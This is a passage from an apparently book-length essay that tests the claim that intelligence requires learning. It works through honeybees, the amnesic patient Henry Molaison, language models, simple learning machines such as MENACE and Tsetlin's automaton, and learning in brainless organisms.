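A bee guided by the wax in front of it needs no memory of earlier combs. Gallo, Bridges and colleagues (2023) report in *Sub-cell scale features govern the placement of new cells by honeybees* that bees line up new cells with small hollows in the wax, like the clefts between two half-built cells. But they don't follow every pattern exactly. In *Honeybee adaptability to square comb foundation*, Shima, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave bees wax sheets stamped with squares. When the squares had sides of 2.4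 or 4 millimetres, the bees levelled the ridges and built normal hexagons. When the sides were 6 millimetres, closer to the width of a normal cell, they built on top of the ridges and curved the walls inwards to make rounded cells.

Two centuries ago, the Swiss naturalist François Huber reported an experiment on how bees build comb. He gave them a hive with a glass roof and floor, and they built their comb sideways from a wooden wall. He then covered the opposite wall with glass. Before the comb reached it, the bees turned the comb 90 degrees towards a wooden surface, making the cells on the outside of the bend two or three times as wide as those on the inside. Evolution could not have prepared bees for glass walls. Gallo and Chittka think the bees may have foreseen where the comb would end up, but want someone to repeat the experiment. The bees had already lived with a glass roof, so they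 might have learned earlier that wax sticks badly to glass.

If Huber's bees were following inborn rules, those rules were flexible enough to solve a problem that no bee had faced before. One could reasonably call that intelligent even if no bee learned anything while solving it. The example does not refute the claim that only things that can learn are intelligent, because honeybees can learn. It shows only that an animal's intelligent behaviour need not be learned.

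### Learning to dance

A honeybee that has found good food some distance away runs in a figure of eight on the comb, shaking her abdomen on the straight part in the middle. The duration of this waggle run shows other bees how far away the food is, and its angle from the vertical shows the direction relative to the sun. Von Frisch, who decoded the dance, thought that instinct governed most of what bees do and that their brains were "not made for thinking" (Giurfa, 2025, *The cognitive side of communication in social insects*).

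In *Social signal learning of the waggle dance in honey bees* (*Science*, 2023), Dong, Lin and colleagues set up five colonies, each with a queen and about 2,800 newly emerged bees, so there were no older bees to dance for them. Five control colonies had workers of all ages. The first bees began to forage at around nine or ten days old. The researchers trained them to visit a sugar feeder 150 metres away, filmed the first dances of five bees in each colony, and filmed the same bees again 20 days later.

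The bees without older companions danced at their first attempt, so the basic dance is inborn. But their dances were less orderly than those of the control bees, their waggle runs pointed in more varied directions, and the runs lasted too long, which signalled a greater distance than the bees had flown. Twenty days later the direction and order had improved, but the distance error remained.

Dong and colleagues concluded that honeybees need to follow other dancers before they dance correctly, and that their distance code is then set for life. But the bees in the experimental colonies were all the same age, so they never met experienced dancers, even later. The experiment therefore does not show whether good examples could have corrected the distance error at 20 days.

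These bees also had fewer followers than the control bees. According to UC San Diego's *Bee dancing is better with the right audience* (2026), a dancer with few followers moves about more in search of an audience, and her dance becomes less precise. This could explain some of the scatter in direction, but not why the scatter shrank while the audience stayed small. It also doesn't obviously explain why the bees kept signalling too great a distance, since less precise dances should understate distance as well as overstate it.

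Genes also affect the distance code. Dong and colleagues cite work showing that honeybee species differ in how long they waggle for a given distance, and that bees keep their own species' code when raised in another species' colony. The distance code therefore depends on both inheritance and early experience, so it makes little sense to ask whether the dance as a whole is instinctive or learned.

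### A man who could not form new memories

Every insect in these examples can learn something, so Henry Molaison's case is a harder test of whether intelligence requires learning. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both of Molaison's temporal lobes to treat severe epilepsy. The seizures became less disabling, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. He could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*.

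Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the case in 1957, in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*. When Milner examined Molaison in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and denied that anyone had spoken to him, though he had just been talking to another doctor. But his IQ was 112, above both the population average of 100 and his score of 104 before the operation. It was 116 when he was 44 and 112 in his early seventies (*Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*).

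The eight-point rise after surgery may reflect his milder seizures or just ordinary variation between tests, but his IQ did not fall. Dearborn's and Colvin's definitions disagree about the educated woman with a failed memory, and Molaison is a real case like hers. By Dearborn's definition, he lost most of his intelligence in the operation, though few people who talked to him or tested him would have agreed.

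One reply is that IQ tests miss what Molaison had lost. *Hebb and Cattell* describes a young man whose IQ rose from 83 to 94 after surgeons removed both his frontal lobes. The psychologist Donald Hebb and the surgeon Wilder Penfield thought the tests could not detect the damage, and suggested studying how such patients learn in social situations, adapt to drastic change and organise their affairs. Molaison, who had trouble finding his way to the hospital bathroom, would have done badly at much of this. But the reply assumes that intelligence includes the ability to keep learning.

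Another reply is that Molaison had learned a great deal before the operation. His vocabulary and arithmetic came from years of schooling, and the tests drew on them.

He could still learn some things. Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching his hand only in a mirror, which is difficult at first. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he also learned the layout of his house by walking around it. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that the tracing was not purely a motor skill, because he used instructions that someone gave him afresh each time. Even so, he must have retained something in order to improve.

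Molaison's case does not strictly refute the claim that intelligence requires the ability to learn, because he could still learn mirror drawing. But that ability is hardly the reason to call him intelligent. If the operation had destroyed it too, he could presumably still have followed a conversation, solved the problems in an IQ test and understood a joke.

### Practice and test scores

In *The Ability to Learn* (1946), the psychologist Herbert Woodrow concluded that the evidence was against his own earlier definition of intelligence as the capacity to acquire capacity. If intelligence were simply the ability to learn, people with high IQs should improve faster with practice, but people's gains from practice had almost no relation to their intelligence scores. People who gained a lot on one task also didn't tend to gain a lot on others, though one would expect them to if there were a single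 ability to learn.

Gains in score are a poor measure of learning. Someone who goes from 40 points to 60 has gained more than someone who goes from 70 to 85, but the second person may have started higher because they learned quickly in the past, and they have less room to improve.

Gains are also less reliable than the scores they come from. Suppose that the scores before and after practice are equally reliable and equally spread out. Then the reliability of the gain is:

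(r − c) / (1 − c)

Here r is the reliability of each score, or how closely results would agree if people took the same test twice, and c is the correlation between the scores before and after practice. If r is 0.9 and c is 0.8, the reliability of the gain is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. Much of the variation in people's gains is then chance, which makes any real link with IQ look weaker. A strong link would still be visible, so unreliable gains explain only part of Woodrow's result.

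Later psychologists found a link between learning and intelligence by measuring how well people learn something new. In 2006 Ben Williams and Susan Pearlberg asked people to learn associations in which the outcome depended on both a word and the key they pressed. Those who learned better tended to do better on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns. In 2009 Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues tested 169 adolescents and found that how well they learned associations helped to predict their general intelligence, even after accounting for working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) and speed of thought.

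These results support using the ability to learn as a measure of intelligence, but only among people whose memories work normally. They do not show that learning is necessary for intelligence, since Molaison had an above-average IQ but scored zero for learning unrelated pairs of words in the 1957 study. The results also provide little evidence about whether bees are intelligent, because a trait that separates more intelligent people from less intelligent ones may not be enough to make an animal intelligent.

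### Language models with fixed parameters

Today's chatbots are built on language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings, called parameters, which then usually stay the same while people use the model.

The model can still adapt within a conversation. Suppose that a user invents a code in which one reverses each word and adds "ka", and gives three examples without explaining the rule. A good model will work it out and apply it to a fourth word. One can write its reply as:

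reply = F(θ, text so far)

F is the fixed procedure that runs the model, and θ (theta) stands for its parameters, which do not change. The reply to the fourth word changes because the text now includes the examples. In a bee, by contrast, the connections in the brain change.

If learning has to last, whether the model has learned depends on what one counts as part of the system. The model itself has not changed, but the model and the conversation together have changed through experience, and will keep using the code as long as the software keeps the text. If the user starts a new conversation, the code is lost, much as Molaison lost new information when he was distracted, although a conversation can last much longer than his 30 seconds.

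Developers can extend this memory by storing notes outside the model, as in the contest entry that kept files on the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Similarly, a person with amnesia can make up for some of the loss with a notebook. Some people would say the notebook is part of the person's memory, and others that it only makes up for the memory they lack.

In late 2026, developers still mostly update a language model's permanent knowledge by training it further and releasing a new version. Between releases, its memory of users and tasks is mostly stored text. Some other AI systems, such as those that choose advertisements, keep adjusting their parameters as they run. One obstacle to doing this with language models is that neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material. In 2025 Google described a method called Nested Learning that is meant to reduce this loss. Another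 obstacle is that a model whose parameters keep changing is no longer quite the model its developers tested.

### Three readings of "able to learn"

The claim that intelligence requires learning could mean that an intelligent system must be able to learn now, that it must have learned in the past, or that it must be the product of a process that learned. The claim is plausible on only some of these readings.

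The loosest reading excludes almost nothing. Stockfish satisfies it because training set the values in its network. A pocket calculator satisfies it because the engineers who designed it had learned arithmetic, and Block's lookup machine does too. If evolution counts as a learning process, every spider's web also satisfies it.

A more natural requirement is that the system itself has learned. Molaison had, which explains why he kept his abilities. But Stockfish arguably has too, and a newborn baby has hardly begun to. The requirement also makes intelligence depend on history in a way that is hard to accept. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy would talk and solve problems just as he did, without ever having learned anything. Davidson denied that it would have thoughts, because its words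 would have no history connecting them to the world. Someone who finds it strange to call the copy unintelligent should treat past learning as the usual cause of intelligence rather than as what intelligence consists of.

The remaining option is to define intelligence as the ability to learn now. This definition is too strict if the learning has to last. Molaison would meet it only because of abilities that had little to do with his intelligence, and a language model without stored notes would not meet it, however well it reasoned about something new.

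The requirement is more plausible if the learning need not last, and a system only has to pick up something new and use it on the current problem. Molaison could do this while he kept the problem in mind, a language model can do it within a conversation, and Davidson's copy could do it too. Stockfish corrects its scores during a search, but this only improves its evaluation of chess positions, and nobody could teach it a new rule by giving it a few examples.

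This weaker requirement is no longer about learning in the strict sense, which means a lasting change. Bees can remember a colour for days, which is evidence that they can learn, but on this reading intelligence does not require lasting memory. Bhambore's ball test is more relevant, because the bees had to use what they knew in a new situation.

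## Learning in simple machines and in organisms without brains

Molaison's case suggests that a person can be intelligent with very little ability to learn. The learning criterion also implies the converse, that whatever can learn is intelligent. Insects are a poor test of this claim because people already disagree about how intelligent they are. A better test is something that clearly learns but that hardly anyone would call intelligent. Engineers have been building such machines since the 1920s.

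### Lamps, whistles and tortoises

In 1929 the American psychologist Clark Hull and his colleague H. D. Baernstein described a device that imitated classical conditioning. Hull's group went on to build several models of this kind, in which push buttons stood for stimuli and a lamp stood for the response. One button lit the lamp from the start, as food makes a dog salivate. Another button did nothing until someone had pressed it several times together with the first. After that, it lit the lamp by itself. If someone kept pressing it alone, it gradually stopped lighting the lamp, as a dog stops salivating at a bell that is no longer followed by food.

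Hull wanted to show that a physical mechanism is enough to explain conditioning. If he was right, conditioning in an animal is weak evidence that the animal has anything more than such a mechanism.

Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots in Bristol, which he called tortoises. One kind, *Machina speculatrix*, could not learn. It headed for moderate light, pushed its way round obstacles and returned to its hutch to recharge when its battery ran low. In front of a mirror it reacted to the reflection of its own lamp. Walter wrote that such behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness", according to Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics*.

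Walter's other kind of tortoise, *Machina docilis*, had similar inner workings, plus a sound detector and a circuit called CORA, short for Conditioned Reflex Analogue. According to IEEE Spectrum, the circuit detected when signals from separate senses repeatedly arrived together. After enough pairings of a whistle with a light, the tortoise moved towards the whistle even without the light.

By the learning criterion, *docilis* was intelligent and *speculatrix* was not. But *speculatrix* could already find its way around and keep itself charged, and *docilis* added only a link between a whistle and a light. It is hard to believe that this link alone made *docilis* intelligent.

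### Shannon's mouse

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, built a maze-running mouse at Bell Laboratories in 1950. A motorised magnet under the floor moved the mouse around a maze of 25 squares, whose walls Shannon could rearrange. The memory was a set of telephone relays, switches that can stay on or off.

On its first run the mouse tried one direction after another until it reached the goal. For each square, relays recorded the direction the mouse last took when leaving it. Two relays are enough to record one of four directions, so the maze's 25 squares needed 50.

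This record leaves out every detour. If the mouse enters a dead end and comes back, the last direction it takes out of the junction replaces the earlier one. On the next run, the mouse can follow the recorded directions straight to the goal from any square it has visited. When Shannon moved a wall, the mouse searched again from the point where its record failed and stored the new route.

In Shipley's account, earthworms needed about 200 trips to learn a single turn, whereas the mouse learned a whole maze in one run. Yerkes's preferred sign of mind was the speed of learning, and by that measure the mouse would rank far above the worm. But the directions the mouse recorded all lead to a single place, so they are useless if the goal moves.

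### Michie's matchboxes

Donald Michie, a British researcher who later worked on AI, built a learning machine out of matchboxes and coloured beads. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes the machine, MENACE (Machine Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine), as a trial-and-error device that learns to play noughts and crosses. Michie later simulated it on a computer.

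Modern copies use 304 matchboxes, one for each position the machine can face when it has a choice of moves. Positions that are rotations or mirror images of each other share a box. Each colour of bead stands for a square on the board. MENACE always plays first, and a person operates it as follows:

1. Find the box with the current position on its lid.
2. Shake the box and take out a bead without looking. Its colour gives the machine's move.
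3. Leave the bead beside the open box, let the opponent move, and repeat until the game ends.
4. If the machine won, put each bead back in its box with three more of the same colour. If it drew, put each back with one more. If it lost, keep the beads out.

On an empty board there are only three different opening moves, because all corners are equivalent and so are all edges. Suppose the opening box starts with eight beads for each move, 24 in all, so that each move has a 33 per cent chance. If the machine opens in the centre and wins, the box holds 11 centre beads out of 27, and the chance of opening in the centre rises to 41 per cent. If it loses, the box holds 7 out of 23, and the chance falls to 30 per cent.

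The boxes for later moves start with fewer beads, down to one of each colour for the machine's last move. A single loss can therefore permanently remove a bad late move, while the opening changes slowly. This is sensible because the machine has no way to identify which move lost the game, and the last one is the most likely cause. If a box runs out of beads, the machine resigns.

Michie played 220 games against his machine over two days. After about 20 games it was drawing nearly every time. He then tried unusual moves to confuse it. These worked for a while, but the machine learned to exploit them too, and by the end it was winning about eight games in ten.

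The person who moves the beads does not need to learn anything, because they only follow rules and could do so without knowing the aim of the game. Michie's computer program did the same job with no operator. Chalkdust's *Menace* describes a modern copy of the machine. Finding the right box and drawing a bead for each move took so long that the builder wrote a program to play hundreds of training games instead.

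### Tsetlin's automaton

The automaton that the Soviet mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin devised around 1960 is an even simpler learner. It is an early solution to the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and can find out which pays best only by playing them. *The Tsetlin Machine* (2018), which combines many of these automata to recognise patterns, describes a version with two actions.

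The automaton has two possible actions and a row of states for each, and its current state determines which action it takes. A reward moves it one state deeper into the row for its current action, or leaves it where it is if it is already in the deepest state. A penalty moves it one state back towards the edge of the row, or makes it switch to the other action if it is already at the edge.

Suppose A brings a penalty 20 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. A gambler who knew this would always choose A. The automaton starts without this information, but one can calculate how often it chooses A in the long run.

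With one state per action, every penalty makes the automaton switch. Over a long time it must switch from A to B as often as from B to A, because it cannot leave A again until it has come back. If a is the share of the time it spends on A, then:

a × 0.2 = (1 − a) × 0.6

a = 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75

So it chooses the better action 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

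With three states per action, called edge, middle and deep, the same reasoning applies to every pair of neighbouring states. Suppose the automaton spends 1 unit of time in A's edge state.

- It moves from A's edge to A's middle with probability 0.8 and back with probability 0.2. For these moves to balance, it must spend 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 units in the middle state. By the same ratio it spends 16 units in the deep state. The total for A is 1 + 4 + 16 = 21.
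- It moves from A's edge to B's edge with probability 0.2 and back with probability 0.6, so it spends 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3 of a unit at B's edge.
- In B's row it moves deeper with probability 0.4 and back with probability 0.6. It therefore spends 1/3 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/9 of a unit in the middle and 4/27 in the deep state. The total for B is 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 = 19/27, or about 0.70.

The share of time on A is 21 / (21 + 0.70), or about 97 per cent.

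More states make the automaton more accurate but slower to change its mind. Suppose that it is in A's deepest state when the two penalty chances swap, so that B becomes the better action. The last column gives the average number of tries before it first switches to B:

| States per action | Chooses the better action | Tries before it switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 90% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 8.0 |
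| 5 | 99.7% | 16.3 |

A bee faces the same difficulty when flowers change. It wastes effort if it abandons a good patch after one empty flower or keeps returning to a patch long after the nectar has gone.

The automaton also needs more states when the actions are almost equally good. *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the IDENTITY- and NOT Operators* (2020) gives an example in which one action is rewarded 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. By the method above, an automaton with three states per action would choose the better one only about 90 per cent of the time.

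In some cases extra states hardly help. *Extending the Tsetlin Machine With Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability* (2020) notes that the automaton comes arbitrarily close to always choosing the best action only if that action is rewarded more than half the time. If action A were penalized 60 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent, penalties would keep driving the automaton back to the edge, and no number of states would raise its share of correct choices above 75 per cent.

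With three states for each of its two actions, the automaton has six states, which fit in three bits. Yet its behaviour changes because of experience, the change can last as long as conditions stay the same, and it can learn the opposite behaviour when they change. It therefore passes the tests of operant conditioning and reversal that researchers set for cockroaches and flies.

### Storing cases and fitting lines

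Learning by storing examples is simple too. Chollet's lookup program, for example, copies the response to the nearest case it has stored. Suppose it has stored the product of every pair of whole numbers up to 10. Asked for 9.9 × 10, it finds 10 × 10 and answers 100, which is nearly right. Asked for 40 × 50, it again finds 10 × 10 and answers 100, although the correct product is 2,000.

More examples would extend the range over which the program is accurate, but would not help it beyond that range. According to Chollet, the way the program measures nearness between cases determines how well it can generalise, however much data it has. He accepts that a learning machine may be intelligent, but not that learning from data guarantees intelligence.

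In 2019 Chollet thought that the neural networks of the time worked much like such a table, though he allowed that later ones might generalise further. The models that have since solved his ARC-AGI-3 games had not seen them before, so they evidently do generalise further.

Fitting a straight line to data, which statisticians call linear regression, can go beyond the stored cases. Suppose that taxi rides of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres cost £4, £5 and £9. The line with the smallest total squared error is:

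fare = 1 + 2.5 × distance

This line predicts £11 for a 4-kilometre ride, whereas the lookup program would copy the nearest case and give £9. Each new ride changes the line a little, so the procedure learns from experience and applies what it has learned to new distances.

Fyshe (2025), in *What is Intelligence?*, considers whether a regression model is intelligent, since it stores information, learns and generalises to new examples. In a loose sense it also has a goal, because fitting the line means reducing its error. She still thinks that calling it intelligent "doesn't seem right", because it can do only one task. She therefore adds the ability to learn new tasks to her requirements, and warns that a system that meets all of them might still not be intelligent.

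### What the machines lack

None of these machines can take up a new kind of task. MENACE has no boxes for a four-by-four board or for chess, so someone would have to build a new set before it could start learning either. The taxi line could fit other pairs of numbers, but only after a person had chosen them and decided that a straight line was suitable. A honeybee, by contrast, can learn colours, smells, mazes and the way home with the same brain.

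The machines also transfer little from one situation to another. A child who learns to block two crosses in a row will do it anywhere on the board. MENACE has to learn this separately for nearly every position, because changing the beads in one box has no effect on the others. It treats rotations and mirror images of a position as the same only because Michie assigned them to one box. Shannon's mouse can start from a new square in a familiar maze, but what it has learned there doesn't help it in another maze. By contrast, the honeybees that learned to match colours could also match striped patterns.

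The machines also have no goals of their own. If the operator removed beads after wins and added them after losses, MENACE would learn to lose just as readily. Nothing happens to the matchboxes either way, whereas a bee that fails to find sugar starves. Walter's *speculatrix* comes closer to having a goal, because it stopped moving if it did not get back to its hutch, but it could not learn. Learning and having something at stake are therefore separate features.

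### Cells that get used to things

Many living things without a brain can also learn. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is yellow and spreads over damp wood. It can grow large enough to hold in the hand, but it is a single cell with thousands of nuclei (Quanta Magazine, 2018).

Researchers in Toulouse tested whether slime mould could habituate. theGIST's *Single-Cell Learning* (2016) describes the experiment, which lasted nine days. Three groups of slime mould had to cross a bridge to reach food. The bridge was plain for one group and contained a bitter substance, quinine or caffeine, for the other two. The moulds on the bitter bridges crossed slowly at first, but after several days they crossed about as fast as those on the plain bridge. Moulds that were used to one bitter substance hesitated again when they were given the other, which fatigue or a general loss of sensitivity would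 not explain.

*Neurons Are All You Need* (Alzagatiti, Glanzman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the habituation can last up to two days. In later experiments, moulds that had habituated to salt and then dried out into a dormant form were still habituated a month later. When a habituated mould fused with an untrained one, the untrained one became habituated too.

The moulds in the salt experiments may remember salt simply by storing it. The same researchers found that the moulds absorbed salt during training and kept it while dormant, and that making an untrained mould absorb salt for two hours had the same effect as training. Storing salt in this way still counts as learning if learning is a lasting change from the individual's own experience, but it is very unlike a bee's memory of blue.

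The pond-dwelling cell *Stentor*, whose behaviour Jennings had watched a century earlier, has become the main subject of research on learning in single cells. It is trumpet-shaped, about a millimetre long, and contracts into a ball when disturbed. If a mild disturbance is repeated, it stops contracting. A cell that ignores weak taps still contracts at stronger ones, so it has not just run out of energy.

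In one experiment, researchers tapped dishes of these cells 60 times, at intervals of one, two or three minutes. After a break of one to five hours, they tapped the dishes 60 more times. They recorded 100 cells on each of 12 schedules. When tapping resumed, the cells contracted nearly as readily as at the start, but they stopped responding sooner the second time. The cells therefore retained something from the first training even when their behaviour no longer showed it. Psychologists find the same effect in animals.

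UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that *Stentor* habituates using molecular machinery like that of neurons, and suggests that learning may be a basic feature of life. Drugs that stop a cell from making proteins interfere with lasting memories in animals, including bees, but *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), from the same research, reports that they sped up habituation in *Stentor*.

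If intelligence is the ability to learn, even bacteria may qualify. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* reports that bacteria adapt to past conditions and pass the memory on to later generations. A bacterium that inherits such a memory has not learned anything itself, though its ancestor may have.

Habituation does not require a living thing. *Engineering Basal Cognition* proposes minimal genetic circuits that would produce habituation and its opposite, sensitisation. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026), which looks for features that habituation shares wherever it occurs, cites work on nickel oxide, a solid whose electrical response to hydrogen gas weakens with repeated exposure. Anyone who counts habituation as learning, and the ability to learn as intelligence, would have to consider whether nickel oxide is intelligent.

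### Conditioning in animals without brains

One could avoid that conclusion by requiring association, as Loeb did, but some animals without brains can also form associations. In 2023 Gaëlle Botton-Amiot, Pedro Martinez and Simon Sprecher paired light with a mild electric shock in a small anemone, which has a net of neurons but no brain. Anemones that had received the two together later contracted at the light alone far more often than those that had received them at separate times. By Yerkes's criteria, this result would move the anemone from his lowest grade of consciousness to the one he called intelligent.

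Box jellyfish live among mangrove roots in shallow water and damage themselves if they hit them. In another experiment from 2023, Jan Bielecki and colleagues put the jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall. According to The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*, the jellyfish took the faint grey stripes for distant roots and kept bumping into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes they were staying about 50 per cent farther from the wall and touching it half as often.

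The researchers then isolated one of the animal's four sensory structures, each of which has eyes and about 1,000 neurons. At first it did not react to moving grey bars. After they paired the bars with weak electrical pulses that imitated a collision, it began to send the signals that make a jellyfish turn away. The isolated cockroach ganglion that learned to control a leg had roughly the same number of neurons.

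The Transmitter also describes Julia Notar's experiment on brittle stars, which are related to starfish and have neurons but no brain. Notar fed eight of them only in the dark and eight only in the light. After two weeks, those fed in the dark came out of hiding when the lights went off, before any food arrived, while the others mostly stayed hidden. Sixteen animals is a small sample, but Notar varied the feeding times, which rules out the time of day as the cue.

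The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, many of them in a ring in its head that some biologists call a brain. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes an experiment in which worms found food in one arm of a T-shaped maze for five trials. In five more trials without food, normal worms still tended to choose that arm. Mutants that lack an enzyme for making dopamine behaved normally at first but were much less likely to return to that arm. Dopamine therefore matters for this kind of learning, as it does in flies.

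Results with worms are not always consistent. Other researchers had found that worms exposed to a certain odour while hungry come to like it less. When Tasnim, Liu and Jose (2025) tried this treatment in *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, the worms strongly avoided the odour in some trials and liked it more than before in others. They could not explain the difference, and they suspected that such learning is rare in the wild, where conditions vary more than in a laboratory.

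Flatworms have a small brain, but they have been harder to train than their reputation suggests. In the 1950s, McConnell and a colleague reported that flatworms could learn that a light signals a shock. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports that neither the old method nor newer ones worked. In one version, 18 worms received faint ultraviolet light followed by a shock, and their response to the light did not increase over five blocks of training. If these results are right, conditioning does not require a brain, and researchers may fail to demonstrate it in an animal that has one.

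### Do peas learn?

In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported conditioning in pea seedlings, which have no neurons. They grew each seedling at the base of a Y-shaped maze and shone light down one arm or the other over three days. A fan signalled where the light would be, blowing from the arm about to be lit for some seedlings and from the opposite arm for others.

Seedlings normally grow towards the place where light last appeared. On the test day the researchers gave no light and placed the fan so that it predicted light in the other arm. About two thirds of the seedlings grew into that arm, while all the seedlings tested without the fan grew towards where light had last appeared. If this was conditioning, the peas had learned to associate wind with light.

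Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, and scored them without knowing which treatment each had received. Markel found no sign that the fan influenced the seedlings. But the seedlings tested without the fan did not reliably grow towards where the light had last been, and Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel had therefore not recreated the conditions the test depends on. The objection is reasonable, so the failed replication does not prove that peas cannot learn, but the claim that they can still rests on the original experiment.

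### Conditioning in single cells

The claim that a single cell can form an association has long been disputed. In the early 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a platinum wire into a dish of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, sometimes with bacteria on the wire as food. More and more cells clung to the wire, and cells still clung when she finally lowered a clean one.

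Critics replied that the baited wire had left bacteria in the water, which attracted the cells to the spot. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* reports that other researchers got the same result as Gelber, but that it disappeared if they stirred the water before the final test. Stirring would scatter the bacteria, but it might also disturb the cells enough to interfere with anything they had learned.

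Other early claims had similar faults. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* describes an experiment in which *Stentor* contracted in response to light after receiving light and shocks together, but the researcher had not tested cells that received shocks alone. In another case, *Stentor* and *Paramecium* seemed to learn to escape from the bottom of a narrow tube, but they were just swimming upwards less.

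Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, used a better design, pairing a vibration from a loudspeaker with an electric shock, which makes a *Paramecium* jerk backwards and spin. The cells increasingly reacted to the vibration before the shock came. Control cells that received vibrations and shocks at the same intervals but never together showed no sustained increase. Alzagatiti and colleagues add that the trained cells remembered for 24 hours.

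In more recent experiments, researchers trained amoebae to go against their natural tendencies. In an electric field, an amoeba normally moves towards the cathode. When the researchers put food-related chemicals at the other electrode, the anode, the cells began to move there instead. They continued to do so for up to 90 minutes after the chemicals were gone, according to Ben-Gurion University (2019). In 2021 the researchers reported the same result in three species. Chris Reid, a biologist quoted by The Transmitter, finds the design particularly convincing, although he has seen no convincing evidence of associative learning in the slime moulds he studies.

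In 2021 the cognitive neuroscientist Samuel Gershman and colleagues argued in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* that critics had dismissed Gelber too readily. Gershman's laboratory has since looked for associative learning in *Stentor*, in an experiment released in 2026 as *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus* and described in Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*. The researchers gave the cells a weak tap, which by itself seldom made them contract, followed one second later by a strong tap. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, the time a cell takes to stretch out again. Over the first ten or so pairs the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, and after that the response slowly faded.

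The rise would be conditioning if the cells had learned to associate the weak tap with the strong one. But strong taps might also make a cell more likely to contract in response to any stimulus, and Refractor's account mentions no unpaired control group that would rule this out. The later fading fits habituation, which *Stentor* shows anyway.

Some researchers doubt whether tests designed for rats and pigeons apply to organisms as small as a single cell. A workshop in Edinburgh in November 2026 took up the question, which the organisers describe on McGivernLab's *Events* page as unresolved. A cell that lives in water absorbs, leaks and drifts through whatever the experimenter uses as a signal, so it is harder than with a dog to separate what the cell has learned from the signal's physical effects on it.

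### The dilemma

Some of these cases are doubtful, but the argument against the learning criterion does not depend on them. Nobody disputes that MENACE gets better at noughts and crosses, or that Tsetlin's automaton comes to prefer the better action. If everything that can learn is intelligent, then a few hundred matchboxes and a device with three bits of memory are intelligent.

Requiring association, not just habituation, would exclude nickel oxide and perhaps slime moulds, but Hull's lamp, Walter's teachable tortoise and the jellyfish would still qualify. Requiring reversal would not exclude the automaton, which can learn the opposite of what it learned before. Requiring fast learning would favour Shannon's mouse over most animals.

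Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to learn has to accept that these machines and organisms are intelligent, perhaps to a very small degree. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say what else intelligence requires, and then show that insects have it. Learning that blue means sugar would not be enough to show that a bee is intelligent, because Walter's tortoise learned a similar association with a whistle.

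## What follows for judging simple animals and machines

One response to the dilemma is to call the matchboxes intelligent, though barely. Researchers in the field of basal cognition come close to this view. They study memory, learning and decision-making in bacteria, slime moulds and other organisms without neurons, because they think animal minds must have evolved from something simpler. In *The cognitive cell*, Pamela Lyon (2015), one of the field's founders, reviewed the evidence for such abilities in bacteria and found parallels with animals in both behaviour and the molecules involved.

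In *Mind Everywhere* (2026), the biologist Michael Levin and the bioethicist David Resnik follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. At a minimum, a system must keep working towards its goal despite difficulties and be able to reach it from different starting points. A thermostat meets this minimum, unlike a lump of granite. Learning is one of 24 further characteristics they list, which range up to language and morality. Their examples include flatworms, whose heads degenerate in water containing barium. The worms soon change the activity of a handful of genes and grow new heads that tolerate barium.

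On this view the bee, the slime mould and the matchbox machine MENACE are all intelligent, to very different degrees. MENACE counts as having a goal because Levin and Resnik credit a system with one whenever treating it as goal-seeking helps people predict and control it. The view is even broader than the learning criterion, since it also counts the thermostat, which learns nothing, as intelligent.

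The word "intelligent" may explain little about thermostats or people if it applies to both. Levin and Resnik reply that a system's place on the scale of intelligence shows how to influence it. A clock has to be altered with tools, a dog can be trained, and a person can be persuaded by argument. That guidance is useful, but it comes from knowing which abilities the system has. Calling a dog moderately intelligent gives us no new information if we already know that it can learn from rewards but cannot follow an argument.

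In *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) report another criticism, that "learning" in organisms without neurons may only superficially resemble what cognitive scientists study. They defend basal cognition research by comparing it with the study of how bodies develop. In the 1980s biologists were surprised to find that very different animals share the *Hox* genes, which help to lay out the body from head to tail, and they then had to explain why animals with the same genes look so different. Similarly, if nearly everything can learn, the interesting question is how a bee's learning differs from a slime mould's.

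### Unlimited associative learning

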